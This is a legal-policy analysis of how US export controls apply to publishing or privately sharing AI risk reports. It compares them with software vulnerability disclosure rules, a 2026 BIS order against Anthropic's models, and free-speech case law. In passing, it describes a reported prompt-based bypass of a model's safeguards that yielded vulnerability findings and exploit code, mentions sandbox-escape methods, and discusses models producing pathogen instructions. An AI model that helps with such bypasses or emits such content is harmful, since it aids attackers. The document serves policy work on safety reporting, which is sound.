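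Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". If British law required a company to provide a model or a report, the company would still have to check whether it needed a US license under the EAR to comply.

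## How export rules were changed to allow private software vulnerability reports

Security researchers have faced the same problem with confidential reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it privately, so that the company can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. In 2015, BIS proposed a rule that made it unclear whether researchers could keep doing this. Governments later excluded such reports from the controls on hacking technology, and that exclusion is the closest precedent for confidential reports about AI risk.

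### The 2013 controls and the 2015 proposal

In December 2013, the 41 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their shared control list. The new entries covered systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", and technology for developing it. France and the United Kingdom had proposed the controls because of human rights concerns, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a joint filing with Human Rights Watch and four other organizations. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold those governments surveillance and censorship systems.

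The Arrangement is not a treaty, so each member has to write its own rules. The digital rights group EFF (2015) noted that EU states had theirs in force by the start of 2015. In May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no license exceptions. BIS said that the technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It also planned to deny licenses by default for items with "zero-day" capabilities, which can attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

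The new entries BIS proposed could cover an explanation of how to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. They did not cover the finished exploit, because BIS did not propose to control intrusion software itself. A good vulnerability report often contains both the code and the explanation, since engineers need to understand how an attack works to stop it.

### What the objectors said

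BIS tried to reassure researchers with a set of questions and answers in June 2015. EFF (2015) replied that month, quoting BIS's statement that "there are no restraints on publishing information otherwise subject to control". EFF was not satisfied, because vendors disclose many reported flaws only in part or not at all. It asked whether the rule would cover a flaw that a vendor intended to patch but not disclose.

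A researcher in Boston could therefore have posted a complete attack online without a license, but might have needed one to explain the same attack to the German company that could fix the flaw. BIS also said that a researcher needed no license to send a vendor a "proof of concept", a working demonstration of a flaw, but that information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery was controlled. EFF found these two answers hard to reconcile.

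Google objected too. Martin and Willis (2015), a Google export lawyer and a member of its Chrome security team, wrote that the company had paid more than $4 million to security researchers around the world. They warned of a "significant negative impact on the open security research community", as eWeek reported. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the draft overbroad and vague, and said BIS's answers had fixed neither problem.

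Among the critics, Anderson and the organizations that joined the filing still supported limits on selling surveillance systems to abusive governments. They asked BIS to apply the technology control only to transfers made to government users or for military or police purposes. This would have exempted most exchanges between researchers and companies while still covering the sales that had prompted the controls.

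BIS received almost 300 comments. The United States went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text instead of amending the BIS draft.

### The two exclusions

The Arrangement published the new text in December 2017. The text narrowed the entries for hacking tools and added a note that exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. BIS adopted the changes in an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect on March 7, 2022, and issued a final version that May.

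Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or jointly analyzing a flaw to get it fixed. The recipient must be "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with the same kinds of recipient to address the incident. Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange, and neither requires publication.

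The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) answer the question EFF had asked seven years earlier. A researcher needs no authorization to disclose an exploit privately to a foreign vendor, even if both sides understand that the information will not be published. The exploit is not on the list, and the note covers any development technology that comes with it. Recipients can include software developers, companies' security staff, computer emergency teams and organizers of "bug bounties", which pay people for finding flaws.

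These exclusions are weaker than the one for published information. They only remove the technology in a vulnerability report from its entry on the control list. According to BIS, that technology would likely become EAR99, so the usual checks on destinations, recipients and uses still apply. BIS also added a note that lets it request information about these transfers to check that people are not misusing the exclusions.

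### License Exception ACE and the transfers that still need a license

The 2017 note covers technology but not the tools that deliver or control intrusion software. For those tools, and for technology shared for other reasons, BIS created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE covers most destinations but not those under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. Its other limits mostly concern Country Group D, which Law360 (2022) puts at nearly 40 countries, including China.

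The table covers cases where the sender is in the United States, no recipient is a restricted party, and the sender has no reason to expect misuse.

| Transfer | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Exploit code alone, to a foreign vendor | No. The entries do not cover exploits |
| Notes on developing the exploit, to the vendor that will fix the flaw | No. The 2017 note excludes them |
| The same notes, to a private researcher in Brazil for general study | No, under ACE |
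| The same notes, to a private researcher in China for general study | Yes |
| A tool for controlling intrusion software, to a private company in China that is responding to a break-in | No, under ACE |
| The same tool, to a Chinese ministry | Yes |

ACE has more generous terms for banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies. The exception does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission. Exploits made for military attacks may also fall under the ITAR.

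The rules for governments are easy to misread. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in one answer that exports to government users in Country Group D need a license even for vulnerability disclosure. But in the preamble to the 2021 rule, BIS wrote that the note on technology applies "regardless of the type of end user". The answer appears in a discussion of License Exception ACE, so it probably concerns tools and other items that still depend on that exception. It would still be safer for a sender who wants to explain a flaw to a Chinese government agency to ask BIS first.

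The 2021 rule also affects reports to the EU AI Office. BIS barred the use of License Exception STA for technology for developing intrusion software, but it put the bar in the list entry. A reader of the EAR's section on STA could miss it, because that section appears to allow the technology to go to Belgium. Exporters can use License Exception ACE instead, since Belgium is not in Country Group D. ACE requires neither a signed statement from the recipient nor a filing with BIS. Brazil is not in the group either, so a Brazilian ministry could receive the same technology under ACE.

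Several commenters still thought the exclusions were too narrow, because researchers also share details of attacks to study them or to prevent future ones. BIS declined to widen the definitions in the final rule, replying that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming products with flaws, was never controlled. One company objected that researchers would have to check whether the people they worked with had government ties. BIS kept that requirement because a Country Group D government could otherwise obtain the items through people acting for it.

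BIS expected the new controls to produce about 170 extra license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate but gave no other figure.

### Which AI risk reports the exclusions already cover

Suppose an evaluator's language model finds a flaw in a Brazilian company's accounting software and writes an exploit for it. The evaluator can report the flaw to the company and send it the exploit, with an explanation of how the exploit works. The definition of vulnerability disclosure does not depend on whether a person or a model found the flaw.

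The answer may change if the evaluator sends the same file to a foreign AI testing body to show what the model can do. Because the purpose is to assess the model and that body is not responsible for fixing the accounting software, the exchange would not count as vulnerability disclosure unless the body was also coordinating the repair. The evaluator could still use ACE for most countries, or report only that the model found a serious flaw in a named product, which needs no license.

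Methods of bypassing an AI model's safeguards are harder to classify. A prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question does not obviously fit the EAR's definition of intrusion software. A method that lets an AI agent break out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for running programs) and then run an attacker's code comes much closer, because BIS names sandboxing among the "protective countermeasures" that intrusion software defeats.

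Even if such a method were on the list, the evaluator could probably report it to the model's developer as a vulnerability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware, and a developer can repair a model's safeguards by retraining the model or adding filters. But BIS wrote its answers about ordinary software and has not said whether a model's tendency to obey harmful requests counts as a vulnerability.

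The exclusion would cover only the method. If the evaluator attaches the pathogen instructions the model produced, those instructions are still classified under 1E001, the entry for pathogen technology.

The exclusions do not cover dangerous-capability findings in biology, because the 2017 note applies only to technology for intrusion software and related tools, and ACE covers only listed cybersecurity items. The nonprofit would still need a license to send Part C, its appendix of pathogen instructions, to Brasília, even if the health ministry there were coordinating the response to the model.

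If the model came from a company in China, the nonprofit could tell the developer that its safeguards had failed, and it could publish part C. But it would need a license to send part C privately to the developer so that its engineers could see exactly what the model reveals. EFF raised the same problem about software flaws in 2015.

### A hypothetical exclusion for AI risk reports

BIS could in theory write a similar exclusion for AI. A hypothetical version would remove the license requirement for technology in a report about a dangerous model, if the recipient was responsible for reducing the danger and needed the technology to do so.

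The model's developer would be the most obvious recipient, since it can change or withdraw the model. Public bodies that coordinate a response, such as an AI testing institute or a health ministry, would also be reasonable recipients. A foreign colleague who only wanted to study the finding would not qualify, just as the 2017 note does not cover general research.

An exclusion that covered only reports to developers would miss many reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers in its sample first reported to someone outside the organization, and that the share was over 80% by the last report. The cases were well-known and successful, so they may not represent whistleblowers in general, but they suggest that people often turn to outsiders after an internal report fails.

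The exclusion would also need to limit what can be sent. The definition of cyber incident response already includes the word "necessary". A similar limit would let the nonprofit send the prompts, the safeguards that failed and only as much of the model's answer as the recipient needed. The exclusion would then not cover a complete protocol sent just to be thorough.

Much of the case for an exclusion comes from the software precedent. A private report exposes dangerous details to fewer people than publication does, so a rule that makes private reporting harder works against its own purpose. A license application can take months, while a developer may need to act within days. In its answers on vulnerability disclosure, the Bureau of Industry and Security called rapid sharing among responsible people "a vital aspect" of efforts to secure the internet.

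But pathogen instructions can stay dangerous longer than software flaws, which weakens the analogy. An exploit loses most of its value once the vendor patches the flaw and customers install the patch. A protocol that a model has already produced will still work in any suitable laboratory after the model is retrained, for as long as someone keeps the file. Mistakenly disclosing a protocol to an unreliable recipient would therefore do more lasting harm than disclosing a software flaw.

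The recipient may also have less need for the technology. A developer that has the prompts can run them on its own model and read the answers, and prompts written in general terms need no license for most destinations. This does not always work, because the model may answer differently the next time and a health ministry may have no access to an unreleased model. The recipient would also lack the experts' notes on which steps were correct, although those notes are what someone trying to grow the pathogen would want.

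People could easily try to abuse the exclusion. Someone could ask a model how to produce a listed toxin, call the answer a "dangerous-capability finding" and send it to a partner abroad. A government with a weapons program could set up an AI safety institute to receive such reports. BIS could reduce these risks by naming the eligible institutions, requiring senders to keep records and banning onward transfer. It could also withhold the exclusion from anyone who had reason to expect misuse, as it does with ACE. But BIS would often learn of a false report only after the technology had left the country, and a strict list of institutions might leave out the countries where a license is needed now.

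The software precedent also suggests that a full exclusion would take time. The United States had to persuade the other Wassenaar members to change the 2013 text, and BIS adopted the change almost four years after they agreed to it. The pathogen controls come from the Australia Group, so its members would have to agree to an equivalent exclusion. BIS could act faster by creating its own license exception, as it did with ACE.

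### Guidance, a wider government exception and a US reporting office

The simplest alternative would be for BIS to issue guidance. BIS could publish answers confirming that a statement of what a model can do is not technology, that general prompts and scores need no license for most destinations, and that a developer may receive details of a failed safeguard as a vulnerability report. Many evaluators would need nothing more. But guidance could not lift the license requirement for part C, and the confusion over BIS's answers in 2015 shows that unclear guidance can leave researchers no better off.

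BIS could also widen License Exception GOV to cover reports to more governments, for example by letting evaluators send pathogen technology to named health ministries or AI testing bodies outside the present group of cooperating governments. This would be harder to abuse than a general exclusion because BIS would choose the recipients, but it would not help the nonprofit reach a private developer in China. BIS moved in the opposite direction in 2021, when it removed cybersecurity items from the part of GOV that covers cooperating governments.

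The narrower control that Anderson proposed in 2015 does not transfer well to AI. It would have kept the license requirement for government users but dropped it for most private exchanges, because the concern was governments spying on their own citizens. But governments are among the most important recipients of AI risk reports, and also the most able to turn pathogen instructions into a weapon.

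Beri and Baker propose an office that would receive and investigate reports of wrongdoing in the AI industry. They recommend rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting and advice for people unsure whether to come forward. They discuss export controls as rules that whistleblowers could help enforce, for example by reporting chip smuggling. If the office were a US agency, it would also help with the licensing problem, because an employee could give it a full transcript without exporting anything.

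Beri and Baker also mention an international whistleblower program, which could help show whether countries were keeping to an AI agreement. A US employee who sent part C to such a program abroad would still be exporting it, so the program's founders would have to settle the licensing question in advance.

Guidance seems the best first step because it would settle the status of most reports without releasing any pathogen technology. The case for going further is strongest when a public body has a specific reason to see the model's answers and cannot reproduce them. A license exception for named bodies would meet that need with less risk than a general exclusion modeled on the 2017 note.

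## How far the government can narrow or override the exclusions

BIS wrote both exclusions into its own regulations, so it can narrow them, as it has for some encryption software and some firearm files. It can also restrict a single company by private letter without changing the exclusions, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Apart from BIS's own rules, the First Amendment is the main limit on these powers.

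### Encryption software and firearm files

Under § 734.7(b), published encryption software in ECCN 5D002 can remain subject to the EAR. Source code is outside the EAR if it meets the conditions in § 742.15(b). Code that uses standard cryptography needs only to be publicly available. If the cryptography is "non-standard", meaning roughly that nobody has published the algorithm and no recognized standards body has approved it, the publisher must also email BIS and the National Security Agency a copy of the code or its web address. Until 2021, publishers had to send that email for standard cryptography too. Object code, the form a computer runs, is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and its source code meets the conditions.

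Paragraph (b) applies only to software. An evaluator who publishes an article explaining how a model broke a cipher does not have to meet its conditions, but one who posts the model's code-breaking program should check them.

Paragraph (c) concerns files for making guns. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule by which it took over export control of many firearms from the State Department's ITAR. Without a special provision, anyone could then have removed the files for a 3D-printed pistol from export control by posting them. BIS therefore kept control of certain software and technology for producing firearms "when posted on the internet under specified circumstances".

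Under the eCFR text, this restriction applies only to a file in an electronic format that is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment, and that produces a complete firearm or its frame or receiver. Books about gunsmithing and online arguments about pistol design are still published information.

The reach of paragraph (c) depends on its exact wording, as a July 2026 change shows. BIS issued an interim final rule (Federal Register, 2026) to take over regulation of certain silencers from the State Department, with some changes effective in July and the rest on November 20. As of August, paragraph (c) mentioned firearms, frames and receivers but not silencers. Under the new rule, a printable silencer file on a public website may therefore be outside the EAR, even though sending the same file privately to a foreign person could need a license.

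BIS could add a similar paragraph for instructions on producing listed pathogens. Part C, the nonprofit's appendix of model outputs, would then stay subject to the EAR after publication. But BIS has so far targeted files that a machine can use directly, and part C is text that a person has to read and follow. A genetic sequence ready for a DNA synthesizer would be closer to the gun files. A paragraph covering written protocols would go well beyond the 2020 change and be much harder to defend in court.

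### What the 2018 Act protects

The Export Control Reform Act does not appear to stop BIS from narrowing the published exclusion. The Act's definition of technology, quoted by Mayer Brown, has no exception for information that is already public.

Congress did write such a limit into another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which supports most US sanctions. Its Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, notes that the EAR has no equivalent limit but describes § 734.7 as a parallel exception that also reflects First Amendment values. Section 734.7 gives weaker protection because it is a regulation, which BIS can amend without Congress's approval.

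The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duties to give notice and take comments before making a rule. BIS often takes comments anyway, but it could narrow the exclusion before taking any. The exemption also removes the usual route for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution.

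### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

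On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needed a license. The requirement covered any export of either model worldwide and any release to a foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

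David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein reported, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. That result weakens the claim that this bypass exposed something new, though it doesn't establish what a more determined attacker could have extracted from Fable.

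According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick gave a different kind of reason in the letter, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

One of the letter's two authorities was § 744.22 of the EAR. In the version the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the license requirement was close to a ban.

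Section 744.22 fits the order poorly. A "military-intelligence end use" means work such as developing, maintaining or repairing listed military items to support a military intelligence organization. The Harvard essay points out that the letter did not explain which of these uses the models enabled. The letter also did not explain why a risk in a few countries justified a license requirement for users in countries such as Canada. BIS could respond that a user in Canada can pass the models' answers to Moscow, but that argument would justify a worldwide requirement for almost anything.

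The other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The statute calls for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify those technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing is-informed letters in general, and a court might have asked whether that answer was sufficient under § 4817.

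The department eased the order after two weeks. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations. Mayer Brown reports that the change also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but did not address Fable. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

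A June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Access to Fable returned on July 1.

The government had used is-informed letters before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says it has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step toward a public rule. HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025. But those letters concerned physical products going to one country, whereas the Anthropic letter cut off hundreds of millions of users.

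Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Because each letter is private, others who hold risk information cannot use it to learn what BIS considers dangerous.

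### Whether § 734.7 could have freed the models

The Harvard essay suggests that § 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" because it removes widely disseminated software from the EAR. Anthropic had offered Fable to the public, and anyone who opened an account could use it.

But § 734.7 requires the software itself to be public, so wide use is not enough. Fable's users received answers, but the model's weights stayed on company servers, so nobody outside the company could copy or share the model. The argument is weaker still for Mythos, which only selected partners could use. It might succeed for a model whose developer posted the weights online for anyone to download.

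Anthropic had a better argument, which was that remote use was not a release at all. Harvard Law Review develops this argument by comparison with ordinary software. The EAR treats showing source code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, but not handing over object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The government might have argued that foreign laboratories can "distill" a model by training a copy of it on a very large number of its answers. But if handing over object code is not a release even though the source can be partly reconstructed, chatting with a model should not become a release just because the model could be distilled.

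The comparison is imperfect because distillation can transfer much of what makes a model valuable without recovering any weights, while someone who reconstructs source code usually wants the code itself. Particular answers may also be technology themselves, as Rozenshtein argued, but the letter did not rely on that theory, since it named the models and not any category of answers.

A court nearly had to decide some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the court to vacate the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion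 argued in its complaint that the department had exceeded its authority and that the models and their answers were informational materials.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the letter, so the department can still assert the same authority, and the next company to receive such a letter would have no precedent to cite.

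### Whether a letter could cover safety findings

The June letter did not restrict findings about the models. Anthropic publicly described the reported bypass in general terms on the day the letter arrived. But the order did interrupt safety research. The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating the models.

BIS could send a different letter covering the findings themselves. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for "any item subject to the EAR", but published technology is not subject to the EAR. If the nonprofit had already posted all of part C, a letter under this section could not control it. BIS would first have to amend § 734.7, as it did for gun files. BIS has not confirmed this reading, but the text is hard to read another way. The same reasoning applies to results that qualify as fundamental research, even before publication.

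For a pathogen protocol, BIS would more naturally use § 744.4, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. Its is-informed provision is also limited to items subject to the EAR.

| Material | Could a letter require a license before publication? | After unrestricted publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, the main finding | No, because it is not technology | No |
| Part B, the general methods | Yes, for any part that is EAR99 technology | No |
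| Part C, the pathogen instructions | Yes, even for countries that need no license now | No, unless BIS first changes § 734.7 |

An unpublished finding is much more exposed to government restriction. The nonprofit can normally send part C to the UK institute without a license, but a letter from BIS could require one. BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk of diversion, which is unlikely at a British government laboratory. After the June order, though, it isn't safe to assume that BIS will limit such letters to unfriendly destinations.

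A letter might also arrive the evening before the nonprofit planned to post part C. In its FAQ, BIS says that the EAR does not cover technology made public by the transaction in question, so under that answer the nonprofit could still post it. BIS might reply that it wrote the FAQ for ordinary license requirements, not for a direct order. The nonprofit would have the better reading of the rules, but its staff would risk criminal penalties by relying on an FAQ. Most organizations would wait and call a lawyer, so even a legally weak letter could delay publication.

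### Support by US persons

Unlike the rest of the EAR, section 744.6 restricts what people do even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. Congress ordered such controls in the 2018 Act, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The exclusions remove information from the EAR, but section 744.6 can still restrict some services that use that information.

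The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* prohibits US persons from supporting the development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license. Other paragraphs cover nuclear explosives, missiles, plants for making chemical-weapons precursors, and military intelligence in certain countries. "US persons" includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone in the United States. The Brazilian journalist in Washington is therefore a US person under this rule, despite being a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

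*Support* includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities. It also includes sending an item from one foreign country to another knowing that a weapons program will use it. Suppose the nonprofit has published part C, and a scientist at a foreign laboratory asks an evaluator to explain the third step. If the evaluator knows that the laboratory makes biological weapons, helping is illegal without a license, even if the evaluator only repeats the public text. No license exception applies, and BIS will refuse a license if the help would make a material contribution.

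BIS protected published information and fundamental research in the paragraph of § 744.6 on advanced chips, but wrote no such protection into the general prohibition on weapons support. A strict reader could conclude that publishing a dangerous protocol is itself support, because the publisher knows the protocol "may assist" somebody's weapons program.

That reading seems too broad. Posting a paper for everyone is hard to describe as a service to a weapons program, and the same logic could make a microbiology textbook illegal. But the case would be much stronger against a publisher who posted the protocol because a particular program asked for it.

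Section 744.6 also has an is-informed provision, but this one is not limited to items subject to the EAR. BIS can notify a US person, at first even orally, that an activity needs a license because it "could involve" support for one of the listed purposes. It might use this power to stop the nonprofit from briefing a particular foreign institute about a report that anyone can read online. This power comes closer than any other BIS now has to reaching conduct connected with published findings.

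In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed extending these controls to cover support for a wider range of foreign military and intelligence users. The text in force in August 2026 did not include that change. If BIS adopted it, evaluators who advise foreign governments would have more recipients to check.

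### The ITAR's public-domain rule

The State Department's ITAR excludes information in the "public domain" from its controls on technical data. The definition, now in 22 CFR 120.34, lists places where the public can find information, such as bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. It is much like § 734.7, but general public release counts only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". The definition does not expressly mention posting on the internet.

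In June 2015, the State Department proposed a rule stating that anyone putting controlled technical data into the public domain must first get authorization. It presented this as clarifying an existing duty. It also proposed making it a violation to pass on data while knowing that someone else had made the data public without authorization. The department received many objections and has not adopted the proposed definition, but it has not withdrawn its reading of the current one.

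The department's history weakens that reading. In 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that requiring private scientists to get a license before publishing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens). In 1980, the State Department told exporters that its technical-data rules did not require prepublication review.

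The same act can therefore have opposite legal effects under the two systems. The nonprofit can make technology uncontrolled under the EAR by posting it, but under the State Department's reading of the ITAR, posting technical data without approval is itself a violation. A leaked file on an open website is probably published under the EAR, while the State Department would probably say that it never entered the public domain.

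The ITAR's definition of fundamental research is also narrower. It covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so an independent nonprofit would not qualify. If part C concerned a modified pathogen on the munitions list, or if a model had produced design details for a missile, the nonprofit could not safely rely on § 734.7 or § 734.8. Before publishing, it would need to settle which department has jurisdiction, and the State Department has a formal procedure for deciding that.

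### First Amendment limits

Courts have considered export limits on publishing in three well-known cases, two about encryption and one about guns. None produced a final ruling on whether the government can ban the publication of dangerous technical information.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. The export rules of the 1990s let people print such code in a book but required a license to post it online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no meaningful judicial review.

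The Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel. The government then relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein renewed the challenge, but the district court dismissed it in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. The withdrawn opinion is not binding anywhere, though lawyers still use its reasoning in briefs.

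Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That holding is still the law in the circuit's four states. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, and did not strike them down. It added that national security interests can outweigh the First Amendment protection, and that what a program can do matters when weighing the two.

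The gun case began in May 2013, when the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for 3D-printed weapons. The company complied and sued two years later. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the restriction while the case went on. It did not decide whether the company was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The majority reasoned that the company's loss would be temporary if it later won, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. Judge Edith Jones dissented and called the restriction a prior restraint.

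The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the government settled in 2018 by agreeing to let the company publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked that plan and later blocked the transfer of the gun files to BIS. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted the second injunction, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decisions to remove items from the munitions list. The ruling allowed § 734.7(c) to apply, but the court did not decide whether that paragraph was constitutional.

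A ban on publishing part A would very probably fail in court. Part A is a public warning that a product is dangerous and that its safeguards did not work, and a government that suppressed it would be restricting speech because of its subject. No court in these cases suggested that the government could require a license for such statements. The general methods in part B would also have strong protection, because they help other people check the finding and do not help anyone make a weapon.

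Part C is a much harder case. The government could argue that the text, like the gun files, works as a tool. The nonprofit could answer that a protocol is written for human readers, so it is more clearly speech than machine-ready code is, and that experts need it to judge whether the warning is true. Both arguments have merit. Courts also protect speech less when the harm is specific and severe, and a pathogen could kill far more people than a pistol could.

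The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, even though Howard Morland had written it largely from public sources and interviews with people in the field. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricts data on nuclear weapons. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The ruling suggests that a judge might temporarily block part C even if the model had only combined public facts. But it was a preliminary order from a single district court, so it binds nobody else, and BIS has no statute on pathogens as specific as the one on nuclear weapons.

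The process for restricting publication would matter as much as the subject being restricted. Any new rule requiring permission to publish risk findings would face the procedural objections that persuaded the *Bernstein* panel. The EAR now sets time limits for license decisions, but the 2018 Act still exempts those decisions from ordinary judicial review. An is-informed letter would be even easier to challenge, since BIS can send one without a hearing or a published standard.

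The First Amendment offers less protection for private disclosures. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid expert advice given in coordination with foreign terrorist groups, while noting that people remained free to speak independently about those groups. Under the same distinction, the government could more easily defend applying § 744.6 to someone who advises a weapons laboratory than to someone who posts a paper. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, a California engineer who had tried to send technical data on naval systems to China, and rejected the argument that the ITAR's limits on such data violate the First Amendment.

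Even a strong constitutional claim can take years to help. Defense Distributed kept its files offline for five years without getting a decision on its First Amendment claim, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic ended before a judge had ruled. If BIS ordered the nonprofit not to publish part C, a court might eventually find the order unlawful, but the ministry in Brasília would have to wait for the warning until then. The nonprofit could still publish part A, since BIS has no power under the EAR to require a license for it.

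## Choosing between publication, partial publication and a confidential report

Someone who holds a risk report has to decide which parts to release and to whom. One report may need several decisions, because the export rules apply to each passage and each recipient separately.

### The checks in order

1. Check whether the passage is classified or falls under the State Department's ITAR or the Energy Department's nuclear rules. If it does, those rules come first, and the EAR's exclusions do not help.
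2. Decide whether the passage is technology. If nobody could use it to develop, produce or use an item, it needs no export license, and the sender can go straight to step 8.
3. Compare the passage with public sources. Anything already public in the same detail is normally outside the EAR.
4. Find the passage's entry on the Commerce Control List and check the recipient's country. If the list requires no license, the sender can share the passage privately after checking for restricted parties and weapons-related uses.
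5. If the list requires a license, see whether an exclusion applies. The sender must be making the passage public, submitting it for publication to an editor or another permitted recipient, or sharing fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish.
6. Look for a license exception or, for a software flaw, the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure.
7. If nothing applies, cut the passage, give it to a US authority or apply for a license.
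8. Before sending anything, check contracts, trade secrets and any letter from BIS about the transfer. The ban on helping foreign weapons programs also applies, even to public information.

Whether the nonprofit can share part C, its appendix of pathogen instructions, depends on the recipient. The UK AI Security Institute can receive it at step 4 because the list requires no license for the United Kingdom, but the health ministry in Brasília cannot. For the ministry, no exclusion applies at step 5 because the nonprofit doesn't want to publish the instructions, and no license exception covers them at step 6, which leaves the choices in step 7.

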